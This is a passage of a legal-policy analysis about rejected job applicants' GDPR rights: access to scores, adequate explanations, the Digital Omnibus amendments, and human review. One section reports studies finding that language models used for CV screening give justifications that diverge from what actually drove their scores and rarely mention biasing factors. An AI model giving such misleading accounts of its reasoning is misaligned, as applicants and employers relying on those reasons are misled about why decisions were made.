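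The court of appeal looked at the cumulative effect of many small decisions. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a statement by the organisation that supported the drivers, quotes the court's finding that dynamic pricing "taken as a whole, affects the drivers to a considerable extent". The court ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data in pricing and allocating work, and Ola to explain its use of fraud scores and earnings profiles. The companies also had to disclose internal profiles and performance tags. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had one month to comply or face a penalty.

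Metikoš reports that Uber and Ola had to name the factors in their decisions and the relative weight of each "at an aggregate level". The information also had to be complete enough for the drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. Uber and Ola objected that this would expose trade secrets. The court replied that withholding everything was neither proportionate nor necessary, since the companies could protect their secrets by disclosing only part of the information.

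The court rejected one driver's request for an explanation. It also seems to have refused further details about passengers and accepted Uber's existing overviews of journey times and locations as sufficient, based on a summary by ComplyCloud, a compliance software company, rather than the judgment.

An employer might cite the phrase "at an aggregate level" to justify a general answer, such as "skills count for up to 50 points, experience for up to 40, and career gaps reduce the score". That answer alone would not tell the applicant what happened to her. But the points she received under each heading are her personal data, so she can ask for them in the copy of her data and combine them with the general answer. She now has a stronger argument under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because the explanation must also cover the result in her own case.

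### Three answers about a score of 58

Suppose that the employer's tool simply adds up points:

| Part of the score | Points |
|---|---:|
| Skills | 40 |
| Experience | 26 |
| Gap in the CV | −8 |
| Total | 58 |
| Threshold | 60 |

Without the deduction for the gap, the applicant would have scored 66 and passed. The gap therefore decided the outcome, even though it accounts for far fewer points than her skills or experience.

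The employer could tell her, "The system compares your skills, experience and career history with the requirements of the role and weights all factors fairly." She would learn that her career history counted, but not whether it helped or harmed her. This explanation is as uninformative as the "equal weighting" that CK received, although it sounds more informative than the employer's first reply.

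At the other extreme, the employer could send 4,000 lines of source code. The code probably includes the gap penalty, and a programmer might find a line that subtracts eight points for any gap longer than a year. But the programmer could not tell whether that line had affected this applicant without the employment dates the parser recorded and the employer's settings. The Court of Justice requires a concise and intelligible explanation, which rules out such an answer, however complete it is.

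An adequate answer takes about 80 words:

> The tool used the skills, job titles and employment dates in your CV. It gave you 40 points for skills and 26 for experience. It then deducted 8 points because it found a 24-month gap between two jobs, which left you with 58. It automatically rejects every application that scores below 60, and nobody reviewed yours. Without that deduction, you would have scored 66 and gone on to the next stage.

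Only this answer shows the gap penalty in a form the applicant can use. It also identifies the data, so she can check whether the gap was really 24 months.

She should watch for an answer that is true but selective. The employer could tell her that she would have passed with two more points for skills. This is correct, since 42 points for skills would have brought her to 60, and it follows the Court's suggestion of describing a change that would have led to a different result. But it draws her attention to taking a training course rather than to the deduction. An employer that mentions only the most harmless change has not described the procedure it actually applied. She can guard against this by asking the employer to list every factor that lowered her score and by how much.

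Even the adequate answer may understate how much the gap lowered her score. If the 26 points for experience represent four years at 6.5 points a year, two more years of work would have added 13. With those points and no deduction, she would have scored 79. A thorough explanation would show how the tool calculated the points for experience, so that she could see whether the gap counted against her twice.

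### When the tool has no fixed weights

The explanation above is possible because someone wrote down the weights. Many newer tools send the CV and the job description to a large language model and ask for a score. Nobody has set a weight for an employment gap in these tools, and the model may treat the same gap differently in another CV. The tools usually also produce a few sentences of reasons, which an employer will be tempted to copy into its reply.

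The reasons a language model gives for a score may have little to do with what caused it. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs and found that the models' decisions often diverged from the justifications they gave. The researchers checked whether the reasons fitted the decision and the CV, which anyone with the records could do. They did not try to find out what happened inside the model, so even a justification that passed their test might not describe the real cause.

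*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents an automated search for factors that change a model's decision but that its written reasoning rarely mentions. The search found such factors in hiring decisions when applied to 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions. In some cases the model did mention the factor, so its stated reasons have some value. *Thought Branches* (2025), which generated 500 responses from a small open model for each version of a CV, observes that models almost never mention such biases in their reasoning.

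Asking a model for reasons can also change its result. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, made 4,000 variants of 100 CVs with subtle hints of ethnicity and gender, and found that prompting models to explain themselves may amplify bias. It is worse if the employer waits for the access request and then asks the model why it gave the applicant 58 points in March, because the model does not retain that calculation and will generate a new, probably plausible text about the CV.

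If the model's summary attributes the applicant's score of 58 to "limited recent experience", this is evidence of what the recruiter saw, but poor evidence of why she got that score. If the summary doesn't mention the gap, the gap may still have affected her score.

The employer can still give an honest explanation, because it knows which text it sent to the model, which criteria and instructions it included, and what it did with the score. To find out how the gap affected the score, it can run the comparison the Court suggested as an experiment, scoring the CV many times as it stood and many times without the gap. It is better to remove the gap by moving the earlier jobs forward until the dates join up, because filling it with an invented job would also add two years of experience.

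Suppose the original CV averages 58 and passes in 35 of 100 runs, while the version without the gap averages 63 and passes in 80. The employer could then tell the applicant that the gap usually lowered her score by about five points and made her much less likely to pass. It should add that chance also played a part. This explanation is less precise than "minus 8", but it is based on evidence and she can understand it.

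Such a test covers only the changes that somebody thought to try, and a realistic CV has hundreds of details that might matter. The Court of Justice has not decided whether employers must run such tests, or whether a test carried out afterwards adequately describes the procedure "actually applied". But since complexity is no excuse for failing to explain a decision, an employer that has neither weights nor test results will struggle to comply, which is a good reason not to let a language model reject anyone by itself.

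### Identical CVs with different scores

Privacy International, a campaign group, has shown how large a part chance can play. For *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, its staff signed up in January and February for free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. They created ten identical vacancies for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. One member of staff then applied to all ten legal officer vacancies with the same CV, and another did the same for the technologist vacancies.

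Talenteria scored the legal officer's CV between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's between 1.9 and 3.3. Manatal scored the technologist's CV more consistently, giving it a 28% match in eight of ten attempts, but it gave a ChatGPT-written version 55% once and 78% another time. Privacy International also repeated Talenteria's AI video interviews with the same scripted answers, and the scores for the legal officer role ranged from 4.9 to 6.0.

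The variation was large enough to change an outcome. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes a second round in which the researchers set Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. Two of the identical legal officer applications fell below the threshold and the others did not. The platform also applied this rule inconsistently. It left those two uncategorised instead of rejecting them, and it rejected two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. An explanation of the score alone would therefore not have accounted for every result.

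Both platforms wrote summaries of how well each candidate matched the job, but neither showed how it had turned these judgments into a score. Talenteria gave one legal officer 7 out of 10, with a summary that listed less than three years of relevant experience and a lack of depth in human rights as weaknesses. On Manatal, when the researchers added a requirement to speak one of several languages, a candidate's match rose from 60% to 70% although the CV listed no language qualifications. A recruiter with only this material could not have explained the rise.

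These were small tests of two CVs on trial accounts, so they don't show how often such tools misjudge people. The products have also changed. Talenteria (2026) replied that AI evaluations of CVs may vary somewhat, but that human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. It said it had since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to GPT-5, made its scoring criteria more specific to each job, and let recruiters override scores. It also said it does not intend its tool to be the sole basis for rejecting anyone. Manatal did not respond.

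A range of 1.73 points on a ten-point scale is equivalent to about 17 points out of 100, roughly twice the gap deduction in the example. If the employer's tool varied this much, the applicant's score of 58 would be weak evidence that she was a worse candidate than someone with 60. The employer would have to disclose this variability to explain truthfully how it reached her result, and rescoring her CV once would prove nothing about the gap deduction.

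### The records an employer needs

An employer can give the 80-word answer only if it kept the right information when it made the decision. The Vienna expert's list is a sensible starting point for tools with fixed weights, though the Court of Justice did not make it compulsory. Employers that use language models need to keep several more records.

| Record | What it lets the employer explain |
|---|---|
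| The text and dates that reached the tool | Which of the applicant's data counted, and whether the parser misread any |
| Criteria, weights, deductions and threshold on the day | How the tool turned her data into a rejection |
| Her points for each criterion and the brackets used | Why she got 58, and whether a gap of 13 months would have cost as much as one of 24 |
| Version of the tool and model, with its settings | Whether a later test uses the same system |
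| Full instructions to a language model and its original output | What the employer asked for, and what the model wrote at the time |
| Every score from repeated runs | How much the result varied, and whether the employer chose one score from several |
| Tests with one detail changed | Whether the gap made a difference |
| Overrides and processing errors | Whether the score really determined the outcome |

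It is easy to overlook which version of the tool scored an applicant. Talenteria releases a new version of its product about once a month, which can change the model or the scoring logic. Some employers connect their own OpenAI account and choose the model themselves, so they can't count on Talenteria to know which model scored a particular applicant.

The employer should therefore settle these matters with the vendor before screening any applications. The contract should require the vendor to keep the records and supply them within the one-month deadline for access requests. It should also require the vendor either to preserve old versions of the tool or, before replacing them, to test how common features such as employment gaps affect scores. If the vendor refuses to explain how its tool scores people, the employer can't answer applicants who ask.

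## Refusals of access and the proposed changes to the GDPR

The employer in the example sent the applicant a poor explanation, but another employer might have refused her request altogether or held back part of her file. An employer that refuses must give its reasons within a month and tell her she can complain to a supervisory authority or go to court.

An employer has few lawful reasons to refuse an access request. Article 12(5) GDPR lets it refuse a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", or charge a reasonable fee for answering it. Article 15(4) protects the rights and freedoms of other people, and usually justifies removing part of a document rather than withholding all of it. Member states can add restrictions under Article 23, but an employer that relies on one should be able to name the national provision.

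### Unfounded and excessive requests

Under Article 12(5), the employer must prove that a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

Under the EDPB's guidelines on access, a request is manifestly unfounded only if it clearly fails to meet the conditions of Article 15. This is rare because Article 15 has hardly any conditions. An applicant can point out that her right of access does not depend on having a good claim, even if the employer thinks her discrimination claim is hopeless.

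Excessive requests are usually repetitive. If an applicant asks the same employer for the same data every fortnight, the employer has a good argument for refusing. If she has applied for another vacancy in the meantime, there are new data, and she can point this out. The EDPB does not accept that a request is excessive merely because answering it takes a lot of time and effort. An applicant who is refused for that reason can insist on a full answer, though it may be quicker to suggest that the employer send the scores and access logs first and the emails later.

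### The rights of other people

An applicant's file often contains information about referees, interviewers and competing candidates. The EDPB's guidelines place the burden of proof on the employer, although Article 15(4) does not mention it. The employer must show that disclosure would actually affect someone's rights in the case at hand, and a general reference to "confidentiality" is not enough. Under Recital 63, protecting others should not lead the employer to refuse all information.

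The employer should therefore look for a way to protect the other person and still give the applicant her data. It can remove the other 399 names from a ranking and leave her row. It can edit the recording of a group exercise so that only her part remains, or remove the interviewers' names from a chat about her. A referee's letter is harder to redact because its content may reveal who wrote it. If the employer promised the referee confidentiality, it has a stronger case for withholding some passages, and national law sometimes protects such promises.

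The applicant can respond to a partial refusal by asking for a list of what the employer withheld, the reason for each item, and a redacted copy of the rest. If the reason is a vendor's trade secret, the supervisory authority or court weighs that secrecy against the applicant's right of access.

### Using access to gather evidence

An employer that expects a lawsuit may object that the applicant wants evidence and has no interest in data protection. The Court of Justice dealt with this objection in *FT v DW* (C-307/22) in October 2023. A patient, DW, suspected that a dentist, FT, had made mistakes during treatment and asked for a free copy of the medical records. FT would supply the copy only if DW paid for it, as German law on medical treatment provided.

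Recital 63 describes the right of access as a way for people to learn how an organisation processes their data and to verify that this is lawful. DW, the patient, instead wanted to find out whether there were grounds for a malpractice claim. The Court held that FT, the dentist, still had to provide the first copy free of charge. Neither Article 12(5) nor Article 15 requires people to give reasons, so an organisation cannot make access conditional on particular reasons. The Court also held that national law could not make the patient pay for that copy to protect the dentist's economic interests.

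Similarly, a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination may request her score and the recruiter's notes even if she mainly wants them for an equality claim.

### When a first request is abusive

The Court set a limit to this in *Brillen Rottler* on 19 March 2026. A man living in Austria had signed up for a German optician's newsletter and sent the optician an access request 13 days later. The optician refused, citing reports, blog articles and lawyers' newsletters that said he systematically subscribed to newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. He claimed at least €1,000 from the optician for the refusal.

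The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), explains that even a first request for access can be excessive. The organisation must show that the person made the request with the "abusive" intention of artificially creating the conditions for compensation under the GDPR, rather than to learn about the processing and verify its lawfulness. As evidence, it may use public information that the person has made many earlier requests followed by claims for compensation. The Court left it to the local court in Arnsberg to decide whether this man's request was abusive.

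The two judgments are compatible. DW had a genuine reason to want the records that did not depend on the dentist breaking the GDPR. The newsletter subscriber, if the optician was right about him, had no use for the data and stood to profit only if the optician made a mistake. The Court also recognised that access may help people sue if they suffer damage, so requesting data to prepare a claim is not abusive in itself.

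The Court listed several circumstances to consider, and they lead to opposite results for the applicant who scored 58 and for a hypothetical man who applies for jobs only to claim compensation:

| Circumstance | Applicant with a score of 58 | Man who applies only to claim |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the person had to provide the data | She chose to apply, but the employer would not have considered her without a CV | He chose to apply and had no need to |
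| Aim of providing the data | To get the job | To have data that he can request |
| Time before the request | She wrote two days after the rejection, which gave her a reason to ask | He writes within days of applying, before anyone has made a decision |
| Conduct | She asks for particular records and does not mention money | He has sent dozens of identical requests and demands €1,000 after each late reply |

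An employer could lawfully refuse the man's request if it had evidence of this pattern. Equality law has a similar limit. In *Kratzer* (2016), the Court held that the equality directives do not protect someone who applies only to obtain the formal status of an applicant and claim compensation.

Suspicion about someone's motives would not be enough to refuse an access request as abusive. *When access requests become abusive*, a German data protection commentary from datenschutz notizen, calls the threshold strict and likely to be hard to meet in practice. *CJEU*, a note on the judgment by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, likewise describes a high burden of proof on the organisation.

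The difficult cases are likely to involve genuine job seekers who have made many requests. Someone who has been out of work for a year may have applied for 100 jobs and requested data from 20 of the employers. The number of requests alone proves little, because job seekers have to give their data to many organisations. If she has also claimed compensation from ten of those employers, one of them may call this a pattern, but all ten may have broken the law. Her applications, interview invitations and correspondence with employers would help show that she wanted the jobs.

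If an employer refuses an access request as abusive, the applicant can ask what facts it relies on. She doesn't have to justify her request, but it would help to explain in one sentence that she wants to check whether a person read her application and whether the tool used her data correctly. She should keep the request out of any settlement talks, because the EDPB gives an offer to drop a request in return for money as a possible sign that it is excessive.

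### The Commission's proposal on access requests

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would make it easier to refuse access. The Commission said the package would simplify the rules while preserving existing protections. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), the Commission estimated administrative savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 but carried out no impact assessment.

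The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets the Commission's wording beside the changes that member states were considering on 22 June. The Council, which represents the national governments, has to agree on the law with the European Parliament.

| Point | GDPR now | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
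| Abuse as a ground for refusal | Not in the text, but the Court recognises it | Use of access rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data" | "An abusive intention" that the employer can demonstrate |
| Requests covered by the new words | – | Access requests | Requests under any of the data subject's rights |
| Proof that a request is excessive | The employer must prove it | The employer must show "reasonable grounds to believe" it | The employer must make its case "in the light of all the relevant circumstances" |
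| Broad requests | No special rule | A recital treats "overly broad and undifferentiated" requests as excessive | The Council removed this |

The Commission's first change conflicts with *FT v DW*. If the GDPR had contained these words in 2023, the dentist could have argued that DW was pursuing a malpractice claim rather than data protection. An employer could make the same argument against a rejected applicant who mentions a discrimination claim. She could reply that she also wants to check her data and whether the decision was lawful, but the employer would still have an argument that it lacks today.

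The proposal would also make that argument easier to prove. The Commission reasoned that employers should have to prove abuse only to a reasonable level, because abuse depends on the conduct of the person asking, whereas employers control most of the facts that show whether a request is manifestly unfounded. The Commission has a fair point that motives are hard to prove, but the applicant usually has even less access to the facts she needs, which is why she made the request.

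In Recital 35, the Commission gives examples of abuse, such as trying to provoke a refusal in order to claim compensation, or offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. These are real problems for a small employer. But the Court has since confirmed in *Brillen Rottler* that organisations can refuse requests of the first kind under existing law. The additional effect of the Commission's wording would be mostly on people like DW, who do want the data.

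If the Commission's recital became law, an employer might call a request for "all my personal data" overly broad, even if the applicant then lists particular records. It would be safer to start with the list and explain why each item matters.

### Objections to restricting access

Trade unions and digital rights groups object mainly because workers use access requests to obtain evidence. In some countries, a court can order a company to hand over relevant documents before trial, a procedure known as discovery. In countries without it, a worker who has to prove her case may have no other way to see her employer's records. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, calls access requests a "de facto discovery tool" and reports that they have helped workers in disputes that concerned only labour rights. The first platform worker whom an Italian court recognised as an employee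 had obtained evidence this way. That dispute was about employment status, so the platform could have tried to refuse the request under the Commission's proposed wording. The foundation recommends rejecting the change.

Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus*, a critique on a policy website, warns that employers could also refuse collective requests backed by a trade union. If a union helped 200 rejected applicants send the same letter, the requests would look repetitive. But each would concern a different person's data, and the combined data might reveal a pattern that no applicant could see alone.

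EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights organisations, objects that the amendments together reduce transparency and access while making it easier for companies to reuse data for AI development. *The Ominous Omnibus*, published by Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, calls the proposal a near-verbatim copy of industry lobbying demands. This criticism concerns the origin of the wording and does not by itself establish what effect it would have.

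The Commission's text is also hard to reconcile with the EDPB's guidelines, which let a dismissed employee request data for use in a lawsuit. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the proposal on 11 February 2026. Nine days later, the Council's Presidency circulated a compromise text on the GDPR amendments.

### What the Council changed

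By June, the Council's draft had replaced "purposes other than the protection of their data" with "abusive intention", a phrase the Court of Justice already uses. Under this draft, an employer could no longer refuse access merely because the applicant wanted evidence for another kind of claim. The draft had also dropped the recital's explanation of why employers should have a lower burden of proof.

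The Council also added examples of abuse to the recital. One is a request made solely to obtain compensation for an alleged infringement that the person deliberately provoked. This is close to *Brillen Rottler* and should not affect an applicant who suspects discrimination, because she did nothing to provoke it. Another is exercising a right with the intention of adversely affecting a judicial procedure. This is riskier for her, because a request during a lawsuit will often inconvenience the employer, who might describe that as interference.

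An applicant could reasonably answer that she wants the data to find out why the employer rejected her, and that accurate evidence helps a court. A recital also cannot override the article itself, which would still require the employer to demonstrate that her intention was abusive. But it would be better to settle the point in the text than to leave applicants to litigate it.

The Council's draft would extend the ground for refusing abusive requests further than the Commission's, to every right a data subject can exercise, including the right to correct data. It would also let supervisory authorities refuse complaints on the same ground.

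### The proposed changes to automated decisions

The Commission also proposed to rewrite Article 22, which gives people a "right not to be subject" to a solely automated decision. The new text would allow a decision with legal or similarly significant effects to be based solely on automated processing "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies.

AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to move away from the general ban on such decisions. The proposed text does start with permission instead of a ban, but it still allows these decisions "only where" an exception applies, so the rewording alone might change little for a rejected applicant.

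The change to the contract exception matters more. The exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The Commission's stated reason is legal certainty. At present, an employer with 100 applications will struggle to show that it needed software to reject people. Under the proposal, a recruiter's ability to read all 100 applications would not rule out using the software.

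The decision would still have to be necessary for entering into a contract, and an applicant could still argue that a rejection never meets this test. The employer would answer that it cannot hire anyone without choosing between applicants. The applicant could also cite recital 38, under which organisations should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. A filter for a legally required licence is less intrusive than a score that counts employment gaps, though the employer would probably deny that the filter is equally effective.

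EDRi had hoped that the Council would leave Article 22 unchanged. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of changes to the provision's structure, and its article of 17 March called the compromise "a step back from the brink". The June draft restored the "right not to be subject" but included the Commission's change to the contract exception, which matters more for applicants.

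The safeguards, including human intervention and the right to contest the result, would remain, as would the stricter rule for health data. The June draft only moves these provisions up by one paragraph. If the change became law, more automated rejections would be lawful when employers sent them, and more applicants would have to ask for a review afterwards.

### Other amendments that could affect applicants

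The Commission proposed to narrow the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if somebody else could. A vendor that knew an applicant only as "candidate 48213" might then have argued that her score was not personal data when the vendor held it. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council agreed in October to keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).

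Another amendment would create an exception to the ban on processing health data, for data that remain in an AI system or its training material by accident. The Council's June draft excludes from this exception data that someone provides to the system while it is in use, so the exception would not apply if an applicant mentions medical treatment in a cover letter and the employer gives the letter to a language model. The draft also excludes sensitive data about a person's voice or image when the use goes beyond incidental traces. This would matter for a tool that scores disabled applicants' speech.

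The proposed changes would give companies clearer permission to develop AI with personal data on the basis of their legitimate interests. A vendor might rely on this to train its next model on applicants' CVs. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that in early October, member states seemed set to adopt what non-governmental organisations criticised as a blanket permission.

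The proposed exemption from privacy notices should make little difference to hiring. It is meant for simple relationships, such as between a craftsman and a client, and Recital 36 excludes employment. The exemption also would not apply where an organisation makes solely automated decisions.

### Four past cases under the proposed rules

The European Trade Union Institute, a research body linked to Europe's trade unions, studied what the amendments would have meant in practice. Turki reports that Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed rules to four workplace cases that had ended in regulatory enforcement or successful claims, including the Dutch cases against Uber and Ola.

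The researchers concluded that drivers would have found it harder to get information about matching, pricing and ratings. The companies could have argued that the drivers wanted evidence for an employment dispute. Workers might then have to write more specific requests, challenge refusals or pay for legal help before they saw any data. In the case about deactivated accounts, Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even though a person could have made the decision.

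The method can show how an employer would use the new wording, but not how often the employer would succeed. Workers had won all four cases, so a change in the rules could hardly have improved their results. A sample that included abusive requests might also have shown some benefit to employers. The courts might have interpreted the amendments narrowly. The drivers, unlike rejected applicants, already worked through the platforms.

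The finding about access depends on the Commission's original wording and would be much weaker under the Council's June draft. The finding about automated decisions would still apply, because the June draft kept the change to the contract exception. Even with that change, Uber might have lost the deactivation case, because the amended Article 22 would still have required it to let the drivers give their side, and the court found no evidence that it had done so for three of them.

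### Where the proposal stood in December 2026

The June draft was meant to become the Council's mandate for negotiating with Parliament, but member states did not agree on a mandate until October. The Council announced it on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The mandate, document ST 14756/26, replaces the June draft as the Council's position and may differ from it in detail, so it is the one to use for the exact wording on access or automated decisions.

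Parliament had not agreed on a position by early December. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the report largely preserved the safeguards for data subjects' rights and automated decisions from an earlier draft. Members then proposed amendments, and the privacy organisation noyb analysed more than 1,000 of those on the GDPR and electronic privacy for its *Ranking* of members of Parliament.

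*Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported on 7 December that Parliament had paused its negotiations because its largest group, the European People's Party, was split. National leaders had asked for agreement on the package before the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely. Until an amendment starts to apply, employers must answer access requests under the existing Articles 12 and 15, and they cannot refuse a request on the grounds that the applicant wants evidence for a discrimination claim.

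## Contesting the decision and getting a human review

An applicant who knows why the tool rejected her can ask the employer to change the result. Article 22(3) GDPR gives her at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision.

An applicant's rights to human intervention, to express her view and to contest the decision overlap, but each adds something. *Human intervention* means that somebody with the power to change the result looks at her case. *Expressing her view* lets her add facts and arguments even if the tool made no mistake, for example by explaining a gap in her CV. When she *contests* the decision, she claims that it was wrong, and the employer has to respond to that. A recruiter who rereads her CV without inviting her comments provides only human intervention. Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues point out in *A Right of Social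 Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making* that an employer cannot avoid these safeguards by putting a waiver in its terms and conditions.

### When the rejection was unlawful anyway

The safeguards in Article 22(3) apply to automated decisions that the GDPR permits because of a contract or explicit consent, as Abraha (2023) explains in *Regulating algorithmic employment decisions through data protection law*. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. An automated rejection that fits none of these exceptions breaches the GDPR, but Article 22(3) does not mention it. Read literally, the article therefore gives the applicant no right to a human review in that case.

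An employer would gain little from this argument, because it would have to admit that the rejection was unlawful. The applicant can argue that the decision was prohibited and that, if it was not, she is entitled to a review. She should add that asking for a review does not mean she accepts the decision as lawful.

Whether the rejection was prohibited can still affect what the applicant asks for. In a review, the reviewer starts from the rejection and decides whether to change it. If the rejection was prohibited, she can argue that the employer has not yet made a valid decision about her, so a person should assess her application from the beginning. The GDPR does not specify what happens to a prohibited decision, and the employer may disagree. A careful review would involve much the same work as a new assessment.

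### Grounds for a challenge

The GDPR does not list grounds for contesting a decision or set a standard for the reviewer. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), an analysis of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, identifies five ways in which challenges fail. One is that the appeal has no clear criteria for success, so the reviewer can decide almost anything. An applicant can reduce that risk by naming specific errors that the employer has to confirm or deny.

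*Wrong or incomplete data* are the easiest to prove. Suppose the parser missed a job and recorded a 24-month gap instead of a four-month one. She can have the dates corrected under Article 16, but it is unclear whether the employer must then decide again. According to a regulatory blueprint that Adams-Prassl (2025) attached to the discussion paper *Should we ban automated decisions?*, some scholars think the courts have ruled out a right to a new decision. It is therefore safer to ask for the correction and contest the rejection in the same letter.

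*An irrelevant criterion* is harder to contest. Adams-Prassl and four colleagues find in their blueprint that existing law does not appear to give people a right to a valid decision-making process. Recital 71 calls for appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, but recitals are not binding. The applicant can still ask why a two-year gap should lower the score by eight points. The employer might answer, for instance, that a tax adviser who has been away for two years may have missed important changes in the law, but a few questions about those changes would test this more directly than deducting points.

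If an applicant took a test without an accommodation that the employer should have provided, such as extra time, having a person reread the result will not help, because the result doesn't show how she would have done with the accommodation. She should ask for a new test with the accommodation, or for another way to show the same skill. An earlier email requesting the accommodation would be her best evidence.

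Unlawful use of health data is a strong legal ground for contesting the decision if the applicant can show that the tool processed such data. The reviewer cannot fix the breach by deciding that the data had little effect on the decision. The employer has to remove the data and assess the application again.

Finally, she can argue that *the score was unreliable*, as Privacy International's tests with identical CVs suggest some scores are. She can ask the employer to score her CV repeatedly, with and without the gap. Stewart proposes a legal right to such tests, which would let people change an input and see whether the outcome changes, without learning how the model works. The GDPR doesn't expressly grant this right, but an employer can run the test as part of a review.

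### What the applicant could write

Suppose the applicant who scored 58 objects to the employer's vague reply of 3 April, and on 14 April it sends her the full explanation, including the eight points it deducted for the gap. The core of her challenge could then read:

> I contest the automated decision of 1 March to reject my application. The tool deducted 8 points for a 24-month gap between two jobs. Without that deduction, I would have scored 66 and passed your threshold of 60. The gap does not show whether I can do this job. Please explain why you consider it relevant, and check whether the tool counted it twice by also giving me fewer points for experience. Please ask someone who can reverse the rejection to assess my application before seeing the score. I would like to answer that person's questions in writing. Please tell me whether the vacancy is still open, which exception in Article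 22(2) GDPR you rely on, and the reasons for the outcome. I do not accept that the automated decision was lawful.

This tool adds up fixed points, so the applicant has no reason to complain about random variation. If the employer had used a language model, she would also ask for the results of repeated runs.

The letter leaves out her medical treatment. Mentioning the treatment would help the reviewer understand the gap, and if the employer still confirmed the deduction, it would do so knowing why she was absent. But mentioning it would also give health information to someone who might hold it against her. She can reasonably leave the treatment out if her other arguments are strong. She has more reason to include it if she needs an accommodation for the next stage or has already decided to claim discrimination.

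The employer has the same time limit for responding as it had for the access request, so if the applicant sends her letter on 15 April, she should normally get an answer by 15 May. In Germany, she would have to send any compensation claim separately by 30 April, because a pending review does not extend that deadline.

### An adequate review

The ICO says the reviewer must meet much the same conditions as a person whose involvement keeps a decision from being solely automated, but the employer needs a reviewer only for cases in which someone asks for a review. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller* notes that the review must also cover anything the applicant adds.

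The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives more practical advice in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation text. It mainly covers human involvement before a decision, but the authority considers it relevant to later reviews too. The authority published a final version in July 2025. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) mentions online job applications as one use of algorithms.

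A recruiter who knows the job would be a suitable reviewer, preferably one who did not choose the threshold or the gap deduction, since few people judge their own rules impartially. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, suggests that more than one person should independently check decisions with a high impact on individuals. A small employer without two suitable people could at least ask a manager from another team to look at close cases.

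The reviewer needs the original CV and cover letter, the data the parser recorded, the job requirements, any request for an accommodation, and the applicant's challenge. The applicant's score is also relevant, but she has good reason to ask the reviewer not to look at it first. The Dutch authority warns of anchoring, the tendency to hold on to the first information one sees. It suggests having people make some decisions before they see the algorithm's output, then comparing their decisions with that output.

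The reviewer could therefore assess the application against the job requirements and write down a provisional result before opening the score and the explanation. The reviewer does eventually need to see the score, to check the deduction that the applicant is contesting.

Even with the score hidden, a reviewer who receives a single application will guess that the tool rejected it, since successful applicants don't ask for a review. The Dutch authority recommends mixing cases that an algorithm selected with random cases that it did not select, so that staff cannot simply trust its output. An employer could adapt this by giving the reviewer six applications without names, including the contested one and some that had passed the screening. The reviewer could then also compare the applicant with people who went on to the next stage.

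The applicant must be able to take part in the review. The GDPR does not guarantee her a meeting, though the blueprint by Adams-Prassl and colleagues proposes a right to discuss the facts with a competent, authorised person. A deaf applicant might need a written exchange or a sign language interpreter, and someone who finds writing difficult might prefer a call. If an applicant can contest a rejection only through a web form that her screen reader cannot use, the employer has not given her a real chance to be heard. The EDPS checklist also includes accessible and user-friendly appeals.

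She should get reasons that answer her objections. Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision reached after the assessment. "We have carefully reviewed your application and stand by our decision" explains nothing. An adequate answer could still be a refusal. For example, the employer might write that it has removed the deduction, but that the job requires a professional licence, which she let lapse during the gap. She could then check whether the licence lapsed and whether the job requires it.

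### How reviews fail

A reviewer can read everything and still defer to the score. The Dutch authority describes an interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership but begins to doubt this because an algorithm gave the candidate's cover letter a 9 for leadership. The number looks precise, while the interviewer's impression is hard to put into words.

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites a study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of experience. Recruiters work with much vaguer evidence than mammograms, so wrong suggestions probably mislead them too.

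In the most relevant experiment on hiring, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some participants received advice from a system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. They were equally likely to follow the advice of either system.

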